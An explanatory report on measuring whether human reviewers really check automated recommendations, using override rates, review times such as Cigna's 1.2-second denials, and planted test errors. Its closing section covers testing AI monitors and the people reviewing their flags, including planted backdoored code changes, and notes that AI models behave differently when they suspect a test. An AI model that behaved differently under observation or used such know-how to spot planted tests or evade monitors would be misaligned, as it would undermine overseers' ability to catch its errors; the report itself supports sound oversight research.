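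The upper limit on detection depends heavily on the tools' error rates, which are missing. If each tool was wrong in 10% of cases, and VioGén's errors were all risk levels set too low, the Polish clerks could have corrected at most 5.8% of the errors, the Catalan professionals at most 32%, and the Spanish police at most half. If the tools were wrong in only 0.5% of cases, all three groups overrode them often enough to have corrected every error. A low override rate is therefore a good reason to measure the tool's errors, but it doesn't prove that officials approve its output without checking it.

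### A case where overrides tracked errors

A fault in an American child-welfare tool allowed researchers to make the comparison that these figures lack. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. From 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool showed them a risk score between 1 and 20, calculated from administrative records. For some reports, a technical fault gave the tool wrong input data, so it showed a different score from the one it should have produced.

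In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores the workers saw with the scores that correct data would have given. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score misestimated the risk, even when overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

The workers also had the caller's account and the family's records. This information probably helped, but it does not guarantee the result, since Skitka's students had reliable instruments and still often followed the faulty aid.

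In this study, a score counted as wrong only if it differed from what the tool would have calculated with the right data. A child-welfare agency might want a broader definition, because even a correctly calculated score can be a poor prediction about a particular child. Errors from faulty data may also be easier to spot than the tool's ordinary mistakes, because the score can look odd beside the family's file. The result is good evidence that the workers' decisions depended on the content of the case, but it doesn't show how often they would catch other kinds of error.

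The comparison separates two rates that the raw override rate combines. The detection rate is how often a reviewer overrides wrong recommendations, and the false-alarm rate is how often they override right ones. These two rates distinguished Ana from Ben, whose approval rates were the same.

An organisation can make a similar comparison whenever it fixes a bug in one of its tools. It can run the corrected version on past cases, find those where the recommendation changes, and check whether reviewers overrode the original recommendation more often in those cases than in the others. This takes little work because nobody has to judge the old cases again. However, it tests reviewers only on the kind of error the bug caused, and the bug may have affected too few cases to give a clear answer. No test of this sort has been published for AI companies' internal reviewers, and Pistillo and colleagues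 propose seeding known flaws to provide one.

### Token rejections and padded queues

To look vigilant, a reviewer can refuse a few harmless requests from an AI agent. When the agent tries again with a slightly different command, she can approve it, and little time is lost. These refusals would not make her look vigilant if we compared how often she rejects right and wrong recommendations, because they raise the false-alarm rate at least as much as the detection rate.

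Reviewers can also be under pressure to approve. If a reviewer has to justify every rejection, her override rate may understate how often she disagreed.

Whoever controls the queue can change the figures by padding it with trivial cases. Suppose a team takes the original 1,000 requests and adds 1,000 more that only ask to list a folder, and the careful reviewer approves all the new ones. Her approval rate rises from 97.0% to 98.5%, and the team can report twice as many human-reviewed actions, although she has caught the same two harmful requests. Padding can also make review worse, because harmful requests become rarer and she has more prompts to review. A team may pad the queue unintentionally, for example by setting up an agent to ask permission for every small step.

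Coverage is at least as easy to inflate. A company that reviews 50 transcripts a week could add 950 harmless ones that need only a glance. Its human review rate would rise twentyfold, but reviewers would see no more dangerous transcripts than before. The company could also raise the rate by leaving activity out of the total, as happens when an employee's agents run without logging.

Reporting separate figures for each level of possible harm would make padding easier to detect, because folder listings would then affect only the lowest level. The team that reports the figures should not be the one that assigns the levels. Outsiders also need to see what the company has left out of the total. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, give them access to its internal systems and data, and have them monitor measures of this kind.

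## Review time and traces of attention

Approval and override rates show what reviewers decided, but not whether they looked at the case first. Most review software also records when a reviewer opened a case and when she submitted her decision. Some also records which documents she opened and how far she scrolled, and a camera can record where she looked.

### The shortest possible review

If a reviewer has to read *n* words and cannot read faster than *v* words a second, she needs at least this long:

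minimum time = *n* / *v*

Adults usually read English non-fiction at about 240 words a minute, or four words a second. When judging whether an overseer read the material, it is fairer to assume a very fast reader, say ten words a second, and to count only the words essential to the decision. At that speed, reading an unfamiliar twenty-word command in a permission prompt takes at least two seconds, and reading a 3,000-word medical file takes at least five minutes.

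The average review time is also useful when individual times are missing. If reviews average *t* seconds and a real one takes at least *m*, then at most a fraction *t* / *m* of them can have been real, even if the others took no time. For example, if reviews average 10 seconds and each file takes at least 40 seconds to read, at least three quarters of the files were not read in full.

The calculation can also show that a review job is impossible before anyone starts it. In workshops run by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers. That is 14.6 seconds per answer, enough to read about 58 words at normal speed, with no time left to compare them with the sample solution. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.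 A manager who saw only their review times could easily have blamed them for a problem caused by the workload.

How much a reviewer needs to read depends on what she already knows. A developer who has seen the same test command thirty times recognises it at a glance, so approving it in half a second does not show that she was inattentive. A very short review time is strong evidence of inattention only when the case contains something that is new to the reviewer and matters to the decision.

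### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known dispute over review times concerns the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), a computer checked whether Cigna accepted the test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. If it did not, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed off denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said, or a fifth of a second per claim.

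An ordinary reader gets through about five words in 1.2 seconds, and a very fast one about twelve. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers describe doctors approving a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. Suppose a doctor knows the policy by heart and needs only two seconds to take in the procedure and the diagnosis. At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, at most 60% of the claims could have received those two seconds. If opening and skimming a patient's file takes 30 seconds, doctors could have done so for at most 4% of the claims.

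The number of claims one doctor rejected supports a similar conclusion without any timing data. ProPublica reported that she rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she worked 40 eight-hour days and did nothing else, she had an average of 9.5 seconds per claim, which is enough time to read two codes but not a medical file.

Cigna disputes much of this account. The scheduling report calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate, and Cigna (2025), in its answer to the patients' complaint, denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The company also told ProPublica that nobody is refused care, because the reviews take place after treatment. A better defence may be that the doctors had little need to read the files. If the list of accepted tests is sound, a mismatch is a good reason to refuse payment, and a doctor who reads the file will usually reach the same result.

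Review times can show that no doctor considered the individual patient, though not whether the denials were correct. This lack of individual review matters when the list is wrong about someone. Cigna refused to pay for one man's $350 vitamin D test, and a second company doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals would reveal few such errors.

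Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California took their allegations as true, as courts do when deciding such motions. The patients' insurance plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. The judge held that Cigna could not read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that at an average of 1.2 seconds per request, the doctors allegedly could not oversee the algorithm. But he dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits and limited the case to patients whose insurance claims had gone through PxDx, since Cigna's evidence showed that those of three plaintiffs had not.

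No trial has yet tested the 1.2-second figure. The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) left two named plaintiffs in August. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The same filing proposed October 2026 to March 2027 for arguing whether the case can proceed as a class action. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

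Legislators have responded too. ProPublica reported in May 2023 that a US House committee had asked Cigna for documents about PxDx. A California law in force since January 2025 allows only licensed professionals to decide medical necessity and bars AI tools from denying care as medically unnecessary. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgement. Neither law sets a minimum review time, so insurers still have to work out what evidence of an individual review would satisfy a court.

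### Two seconds at a browser warning

Usage data from Google's Chrome browser in 2013 shows similar haste among ordinary computer users. When Chrome could not verify a website's security certificate, it showed a full-page warning, and users went on to the site 70.2% of the time. Of those who went on, 47% decided within 1.5 seconds, enough time to read about six words. Those who turned back took longer, and 47% of them decided within 3.5 seconds. Users opened the fuller explanation for only 1.6% of warnings.

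Users also dismissed warnings faster when the problem was more common. Certificates from an issuer that Chrome didn't trust caused 56% of the warnings. Users dismissed 81.8% of these, and about half of those dismissals came within 1.7 seconds. Warnings about expired certificates were rarer. Users dismissed 57.4% of them, and about half of those dismissals came within 2.7 seconds. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but the pattern also means that some users noticed which warning they had.

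A quick click could also be sensible. Many warnings came from harmless websites whose owners had set them up badly, and Chrome did not remember exceptions, so a user could see the same warning every day on a site she knew. The click times rule out a careful reading of the warning on that occasion, but the user may have already judged the site safe. The times also don't show how many of the sites were dangerous.

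### Why a long time proves little

When a file stays open for ten minutes, the reviewer may have been studying it or may have been away from her desk. Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking. One described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another said that even a long exchange with an AI could be mindless if the user's replies were mostly "yes", "no" or a request to fix something.

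A pause at the screen is also ambiguous, because it doesn't necessarily mean the person is thinking. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) grouped people's mouse movements, scrolls and clicks into sequences and compared them with how heavily each person over-relied on a chatbot. The habits of people who over-relied on it included pausing before writing a prompt and switching back and forth between the chatbot and the task, with a single scroll on one page and a click on the other.

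A shorter review time does not always mean a worse review. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A manager who compared average times before and after such a redesign could wrongly conclude that reviewers had become careless.

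How a reviewer's time varies from case to case is a more useful measure. An engaged reviewer usually spends longer on a long or unfamiliar request than on a short routine one. If she spends six seconds on both a ten-word command and a 300-word script, the content probably isn't affecting how she works.

This comparison also helps to interpret changes in review time over a shift. Reviewers get faster with practice as well as with fatigue, so a falling average could result from either. But if long cases took a reviewer more time than short ones in the morning and no longer do by late afternoon, practice is a poor explanation. An organisation could run the same check on long sessions with AI agents, in which people catch fewer dangerous commands as the prompts add up, or on content moderators, who often have only seconds for each item.

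### Opened evidence and eye movements

If the case depends on a particular document, a log of whether the reviewer opened it is often better evidence than the time she took. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) recorded whether people answering questions about a video watched the segment that held the answer, asked an AI assistant, or did both. For short videos, participants asked the assistant and then checked its answer against the video in 7.9% of recorded sequences when the assistant was helpful and 15.7% when it gave deceptive answers. For long videos, the shares were 9.9% and 13.8%. Some participants evidently noticed implausible answers and checked them, but they were a minority.

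A reviewer can open a document without reading it. Eye-tracking can show whether her gaze passed over the line that mattered, but not whether she took it in. In 2013 the psychologist Trafton Drew and two colleagues inserted a picture of a gorilla into lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to search the scans for nodules. Twenty did not report the gorilla, and the eye-tracker showed that twelve of those twenty had looked straight at it.

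Gaze carries some information about a person's judgement. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they chose between two AI-generated images, a task that resembles how AI companies collect human ratings for training. Gaze predicted which image a person would choose with 68% accuracy, compared with about half for guessing. It predicted how confident they were with 66% accuracy, mainly because unsure people switched between the images more often. The task had no right answer, so neither figure measures how well gaze predicts whether a reviewer will catch an error.

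Even if it did predict lapses that well, it would be of limited use for judging a single decision. Suppose a tool correctly classified 68% of attentive reviews and 68% of inattentive ones, and 5% of a reviewer's 1,000 reviews were inattentive. The tool would flag 34 of the 50 inattentive reviews and 304 of the 950 attentive ones, so about nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. An employer could still use it to compare average attention across screens or shift lengths.

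In their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues used sensors to record programmers' gaze and pulse, and software to log their cursor movements, clicks and exchanges with the agent. The programmers often missed hidden defects but readily identified faulty code when a check visibly failed. Dissanayake and colleagues argue that signs of engagement are not enough, and that researchers must also ask whether the checks a person made could have revealed the problem.

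### How drivers got around attention sensors

Carmakers have been trying to verify attention for longer than AI companies have. Many cars can now stay in their lane and keep their distance from the car ahead by themselves, but the driver must keep watching the road. Early versions of these systems checked this with a sensor in the steering column that detected small turning forces from the driver's hands.

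A weight on the steering wheel produces the same force as a driver's hand. Companies sold devices to fool the sensor this way, and in 2018 the US road-safety regulator told the maker of one, the Autopilot Buddy, to stop. In 2021 Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, hung a weighted chain on a Tesla's steering wheel and got the car to drive around a closed track with nobody in the driver's seat. The sensor could also fail to detect a driver who was watching the road but holding the wheel lightly.

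Cameras measure something closer to attention. In 2017, General Motors introduced a hands-free system that used a camera to track the driver's head and eyes, and Tesla began using its cabin camera to monitor drivers in 2021. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new car models since July 2024, and set July 2026 as the date for extending the requirement to all new cars. But when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, rated the safeguards in 14 partly automated systems in 2024, it found 11 poor and only one acceptable, and gave none its top grade.

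The IIHS also studied how drivers adapt to attention reminders. Fourteen people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot drove with it for a month, covering about 12,000 miles with the system on and triggering 3,858 warnings. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, and they let fewer warnings escalate as they learned the sequence. But video from the cars showed that, around the time of the warnings, they spent more time looking away, doing other things or keeping both hands off the wheel than they had at first. Someone with only the system's record could have concluded that the drivers had become better supervisors.

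These drivers all got around the system without using a weight. They learned how inattentive they could be and what they had to do to pass its checks, probably without thinking of this as cheating. A reviewer who has to click "still here" every few minutes, or scroll to the bottom of a file before the approve button works, can learn the same habit.

### Minimum times and speed targets

An employer might respond to very short reviews by disabling the approve button for the first ten seconds. This gives a willing reviewer time to read and may interrupt a click made out of habit. But an unwilling reviewer can wait ten seconds without reading, and the log will show a plausible time. The employer also loses the clearest evidence of inattention that review times can provide, because the log no longer contains impossibly short reviews.

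The browser data suggest that small obstacles have little effect on people who have already decided to proceed. Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning, and 84% of those who made the first two also made the third. Chrome's users went past its malware warning more often than Firefox's users did (23.2% against 7.2%), even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one, but the two warnings also differed in other ways.

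Redesigning Chrome's certificate warning worked better. When Google changed the design to steer people visually towards the safe choice, the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62%. That may well have protected people, but a prominent button can make users more cautious about every site (a change in criterion, in signal detection theory) without helping them tell dangerous sites from harmless ones (sensitivity).

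A minimum review time also has to fit the workload. Reviewing 300,000 claims takes doctors 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but 5,000 hours at one minute each, which is about two months of full-time work for sixteen doctors. If an employer imposes a one-minute minimum without hiring more doctors, reviewers will fall behind and look for shortcuts.

Employers more often press reviewers to work fast. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director whose employer tracked every minute its doctors spent on cases. Day caught wrong names, body parts and diseases in files that nurses had prepared. One file listed the mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Correcting it averted an almost certain denial. Day said her bosses put her on a performance improvement plan and told her to work faster.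 The time she spent finding these errors counted against her on a scorecard that records only speed.

It is therefore safer to use review times to decide what to investigate than to set them as targets. An employer can tell reviewers that it logs their times, flag decisions made in less than the minimum reading time, and have someone examine the workload and the cases before drawing conclusions about the reviewer. It should do the same with unusually slow reviewers, who may be finding what others miss.

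### What employers may record

The law limits how closely an employer can monitor its reviewers. The GDPR requires monitoring to have a lawful basis, be proportionate to its purpose, and be disclosed to employees. European data protection authorities hold that employees' consent is rarely valid, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. In Germany, the works council, which represents employees, has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance.

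Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act doesn't treat fatigue as an emotion, so a tool that detects drowsiness is probably lawful, but one that infers boredom or frustration from a reviewer's face could be illegal. The Act also classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, so from December 2027 a company that uses such a tool to check whether its overseers are paying attention will have to assign a person to oversee the tool.

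American law is looser and varies by state. Employers can generally monitor work computers for business reasons. New York requires them to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects scans of a person's face geometry or iris, and this requirement may cover some eye-tracking systems.

These rules and the evidence both favour the less intrusive measures. Decision times and records of opened files usually exist already, and they can show that a review did not happen. A camera on the reviewer's face intrudes more on her privacy, and recording where she looks does not establish that she noticed what was there. In one study, twelve radiologists looked at an image of a gorilla in a scan and did not report it.

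## Planting known errors to test reviewers

An organisation can measure a reviewer's detection rate without knowing which real cases are bad. It mixes planted errors, which are bad cases it made itself, into her real work and counts how many she rejects. Airports test baggage screeners this way with fake weapons, and American clinical laboratories have to analyse samples whose correct results they do not know.

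### How to run the test

Suppose a software company wants to test the developers who approve its coding agents' commands. It could do so in seven steps.

1. Choose the errors that would do the most harm if someone approved them, rather than those that are easiest to write. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) documented a similar approach in 2019. According to GAO's *Aviation Security*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office, the agency considers threat, vulnerability and consequence when it chooses scenarios for undercover tests.
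2. Build each case from a real failure, such as an agent's past attempt to delete the only copy of some data. Change the names and dates so that nobody recognises the incident, but keep the kind of explanation that the agent normally gives, because the reviewer's job includes seeing through it.
3. Ask at least two experts who did not write the case to judge it. They should agree that it is bad, and that a competent reviewer could discover this from the information on her screen in the time she has. If she couldn't, a miss would reveal nothing about her attention.
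4. Place the cases at random among real requests, across reviewers and hours of the day. Whoever keeps the list should not belong to the reviewers' team.
5. Record the decision, the reason the reviewer gives, how long she took and which files she opened.
6. Stop the action before it can do harm. The approve button on a planted request should trigger nothing, and the company should check this with a harmless command first.
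7. Tell the reviewer straight after her decision that the case was a test, and explain what was wrong with it.

The company should also pair each bad case with a similar good one. If the bad case is a request to delete a folder with no backup, the good one could be a request to delete a similar folder that has a backup. Ghanem includes matched flaw-free cases in a protocol for measuring how often a checker misses an AI's errors. Without the good cases, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything that looked unusual.

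Suppose two developers each reject 14 of 20 bad requests, but one also rejects 2 of the 20 harmless twins and the other rejects 8. The first has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.81 and the second 0.78, so the first is much better at telling good requests from bad. Their false-alarm rates don't predict how many harmless requests each developer would block on a normal day, because the twins look more suspicious than most real requests.

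### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, bomb or other weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener should spot it and call for a search. If she does, the software displays a message that it was a test. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), TSA security directors at each airport check the results monthly, and a screener who falls below a target percentage has to take remedial training. The TSA keeps both the target and the scores secret.

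The agency also adjusts the difficulty of the images. It may replace an image that screeners nearly always catch with a harder one, and it re-examines images they often miss to check whether they are unrealistically hard. This keeps the test useful but makes scores hard to compare over time, because a falling average could reflect harder images rather than worse screening.

Many results never reached TSA headquarters, and nearly 14% of airports reported none in fiscal year 2013. Some new X-ray machines were incompatible with the software, so staff had turned the projection off for long periods. On some older machines, someone had to upload the results by hand. The TSA had no process for checking that every airport had reported. An organisation that plants errors should therefore count how many its reviewers received, as well as how many they caught.

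Some of the fake weapons also look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 of the airport's projected images. They considered 34% unrealistic because the weapon sat at an odd angle, seemed to pass through another object, or was somewhere no terrorist would have put it. One screener's example was a gun lying on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of images unrealistic when the software had added a weapon to loose items in a tray, but only 8% when the weapon was in a bag.

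Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the projected weapons on average. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real weapons the screeners would catch. However, they cite evidence that screeners who do better on projected images also do better on a certification test of threat detection, so the scores can still help compare screeners.

The TSA also sends people through checkpoints with hidden prohibited items. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports where local staff had been running them. Screeners did worse against the contractor's testers, and the TSA concluded that its earlier pass rates had probably been too high. The gap between the two sets of results narrowed over the next six months, after headquarters discussed the findings with local managers. Officials at 7 of the 10 airports that GAO contacted said it was hard to find testers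 whom the screeners would not recognise. A software company could likewise overestimate its reviewers if every planted request came from the same colleague's account.

### Samples sent to clinical laboratories

Pistillo and colleagues cite the American rules for clinical laboratories as another precedent. An outside body sends a laboratory samples without disclosing the correct results, and the laboratory has to process them alongside patients' samples. For most tests, the samples come in sets of five, three times a year. A laboratory passes a set if it gets at least four right, and it can face sanctions if it does badly.

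The rules require the staff who normally do the test to do this one too, and forbid them to repeat it more often than they would for a patient, send the sample to another laboratory, or compare answers with one before the deadline. These restrictions are necessary because staff can usually tell which samples are tests from how they arrive. Even if everyone obeys the rules, staff may concentrate harder than usual on a test sample, so a good result is better evidence of what a laboratory can do than of how carefully it usually handles patients' samples.

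Five samples are also very few. A laboratory that got three results in ten wrong, with independent errors, would still have about a 53% chance of passing a set. The rules partly make up for this by requiring repeated tests and treating repeated failures more seriously than a single one.

### Why planting errors makes reviewers more vigilant

People miss more targets when targets are rare, as Wolfe and colleagues found. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyzed millions of rounds of Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage, and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items.

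Researchers have had little success in reducing this effect by making people search more thoroughly. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several attempts that failed, including showing people which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at and making them wait before they could answer. The failure of enforced waiting is another reason to doubt that disabling an approve button for ten seconds would help much.

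Planting extra targets helped people find real ones in experiments by Becker and colleagues. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 real searches, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra searches, each containing a T and followed by feedback, the students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, planting raised detection of real targets from 68% to about 76%. The researchers concluded that planting works by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit. Caruso and colleagues describe a similar effect in earlier studies, where a short burst of frequent targets with feedback led people to expect more targets afterwards.

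A test with planted errors raises the vigilance it measures. Suppose 2 of every 1,000 requests from an agent are harmful, and the company plants 20 more per 1,000. Harmful requests become about eleven times as common. If the company stops planting them after a month, its developers will probably become less vigilant, and that month's score will overstate how well they do afterward. Planting errors permanently, as airports do, would be better because the measured rate would then reflect the conditions in which people normally work.

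The benefit may be smaller at work than in the laboratory. The extra searches in the first experiment raised the share of searches containing a target from 10% to 25%, a much larger increase than most employers could manage. Also, a command that deletes data does not stand out from its surroundings the way a letter does.

The choice of planted errors also affects what reviewers notice. In another experiment, participants looked for both Ts and Os. When every planted target was of one kind, detection of that kind improved the most, and detection of the other did not improve. Eye-tracking suggested that people looked first at shapes resembling the target planted most often. If a company plants only dangerous deletions, its reviewers may therefore get better at stopping deletions but remain just as likely to approve a command that sends a password to a stranger.

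### Errors that are neither obvious nor unfair

Good planted errors are hard to write, as recent tests of AI reviewers show. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to review them. The first batch of errors was too easy to be useful. Better ones came from deleting information as well as inserting mistakes, for example by removing the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. The best system caught 71 of the final 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions.

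Omissions matter for human reviewers too, since an AI's summary of a medical file or a code change can mislead by leaving something out. They are also harder to judge fairly, because a reviewer can only notice that something is missing if she knows what should be there. The experts in step 3 therefore need to agree on what a complete case would contain. Litvak did not check every error by hand or measure false alarms. Some of the highest-scoring systems also made the most comments, and nobody knows how many of those were wrong.

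Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) planted errors more systematically in *Tampered ML*. They took descriptions of machine-learning experiments from published papers and introduced one methodological flaw into each, usually by changing about 2% of the text. They then used automated checks to test whether the edit would change the experiment that someone actually ran, whether a reader could detect the flaw from the text alone, and whether the wording revealed which version had been altered. If a pair of original and altered descriptions failed, the software tried once to repair it and discarded it if that didn't work.

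Even so, after people with graduate training examined a sample of the 1,858 pairs, the researchers estimated that only 86% were valid. A similar failure rate would distort a test of human reviewers. If 14% of the "bad" cases were fine, a reviewer who judged every case correctly would score 86% on those cases, and her employer might send her for retraining she didn't need.

Ebadian and colleagues also made their test harder by removing pairs that a panel of AI models got right. That makes sense for a test of AI, but people may find different errors difficult. A company that wants to know how hard its planted errors are should try them on colleagues who will not take the test.

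### Telling inattention from inability

A reviewer may miss an error because she did not look or because she did not understand what she saw. To find out which, the company can plant errors of graded difficulty in her normal work and give her similar errors in a quiet session, where she has plenty of time and knows that some cases contain errors. Ghanem measures competence with a periodic test taken without AI help, and measures vigilance separately by tracking the catch rate on planted faults over time.

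If she either reads a case properly or does not read it at all, her results should follow a simple rule:

detection rate at work = share of cases she reads properly × detection rate in the quiet session

Suppose two reviewers, Dora and Emil, get these results.

| | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Easy errors, quiet session | 95% | 95% |
| Easy errors, at work | 57% | 95% |
| Hard errors, quiet session | 50% | 10% |
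| Hard errors, at work | 30% | 10% |

Dora's detection rate at work is 60% of her rate in the quiet session for both kinds of error, which suggests that she is reading about three cases in five. Emil catches errors as often at work as in the quiet session, but he misses most of the hard ones in both. Dora probably needs fewer requests or more breaks, while Emil needs training or a colleague to handle the difficult cases.

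A reviewer who skims everything may catch the easy errors and miss the hard ones, just as Emil does, so graded errors alone can mislead. The quiet session distinguishes the two, because a skimmer with the necessary skill will catch many more of the hard errors when she slows down. The record of opened files can also help, because if she approved a planted error without opening the only file that revealed it, lack of skill is not the main explanation.

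Some reviewers will have noticed the error and approved it anyway, perhaps because a rejection means writing a report. The company can find out by asking reviewers when it tells them about the test.

### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the range of true detection rates that fit such a result, runs from about 48% to 85%. If she catches 140 of 200, it runs from about 63% to 76%. A company that requires a detection rate of at least 60% could not tell from the first result whether she meets its standard, but could be fairly confident from the second that she does.

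A company may want to show instead that a reviewer hardly ever misses. If she catches *n* errors without a miss, it can be 95% confident that her miss rate is below *m*, provided that

(1 − *m*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

To show that her miss rate is below 5%, a reviewer has to catch 59 planted errors in a row. To show that it is below 1%, she has to catch 299. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the same calculation to work out how many AI drafts someone should check and find correct before it is reasonable to stop checking.

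This test is hard even for very good reviewers. A reviewer who misses only 2% of errors has about a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row. If the company allows one miss, it needs 93 planted errors to reach the same confidence, and her chance of passing rises to about 44%. The company has to fix the number of planted errors in advance, because if it keeps testing her until she happens to catch 59 in a row, the result no longer supports the claim.

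Detecting changes over time also takes many planted errors. If reviewers catch 80% of them in the morning but 60% in the late afternoon, the company would need to plant about 82 in each period to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop.

If a developer handles 200 requests a day and 1% of them are planted errors, she will see 59 in about six weeks and 200 in about five months. The company can get an answer sooner by combining the results of ten developers, who would see 200 between them in two weeks. But a team average of 70% could mean that everyone catches about 70%, or that half the team catches 95% and the other half 45%.

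### Deception, recognisable tests and cost

Planting errors involves deceiving staff, at least for a moment, and they may resent it or feel that their employer is trying to catch them out. The company can avoid much of the deception by telling staff that it plants errors, who will see the results and what happens when they miss one, without saying which cases are tests. It should also use the first results to fix the workload and the training before using any to judge individuals. Testing can also cause problems of its own. TSA screeners complained that parts of their annual certification exam caused unnecessary anxiety and affected their performance, so in 2015 the agency spread the exam over the year and allowed practice runs. Pass rates rose, though the practice runs may also have made the exam easier.

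A more serious danger is that a reviewer will mistake a real attack for a test. She may reject the command but not warn anyone, because she assumes her employer wrote it. This is a good reason to tell her immediately when a case was planted, so that she knows to treat any case without such a message as real.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests or warn one another about them. Ghanem recommends keeping test cases secret and replacing them regularly, and Litvak accepts that publishing the 100 planted errors has made them useless for future tests. The company can check how well the planted cases are disguised by showing reviewers a mixture of planted and real bad cases and asking which were planted. If reviewers do much better than chance, the detection rate probably overstates how often they catch real errors.

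Planting errors mostly takes experts' time, because they have to write, check and replace the cases. It takes less of the reviewers' time. If a company adds 20 bad cases and 20 good twins to every 1,000 requests, it increases reviewers' work by 4%. The alternative, judging enough real requests to find the bad ones among them, usually takes more work. Planting errors makes most sense where a missed error could do serious harm and where real ones are too rare to count.

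### Testing the people behind AI monitors

AI companies plant errors to test the AI monitors that watch their agents. Apollo Research has put failures of varying severity into real records of agents' work to see which ones Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors miss. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues reported that nobody had published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic said that it had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Anthropic has measured how often paid testers block dangerous commands, but those testers were not the staff who review its monitors' flags.

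Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all their agents' activity and report the share that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss. This measure covers the whole process, including activity that no monitor sees. However, a single figure would not show whether the monitors or the people had failed, so companies should also report the miss rate for each.

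Anthropic would also have to test the human reviewers directly, because few planted flaws would reach them through the monitors. Its staff read only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, so if they chose at random, the monitors would have to flag 40,000 planted flaws for staff to see 20. Anthropic filters the flags first, so a serious flaw should have better odds, but adding test cases to the reviewers' own queue would be much quicker. At five a week, reaching 59 test cases would take 12 weeks. Those five would also make up about a tenth of the transcripts reviewers read each week, which could make them more alert than usual.

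A second proposal covers decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model internally. The company would occasionally submit a flawed proposal from an AI agent and report how often the people in charge override it. This would address rubber-stamping where it could do the most damage, but such decisions are rare, so there would be few tests. If the people in charge overrode all five flawed proposals in a year, their true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. Pistillo and colleagues also caution that tests like these probably overstate detection, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

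Catching a flaw is of limited use if the agent carries on for hours afterwards. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose measuring the time from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to the repair. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. Measuring only the time until the review began would have missed that last interval, which was about nine-tenths of the delay.

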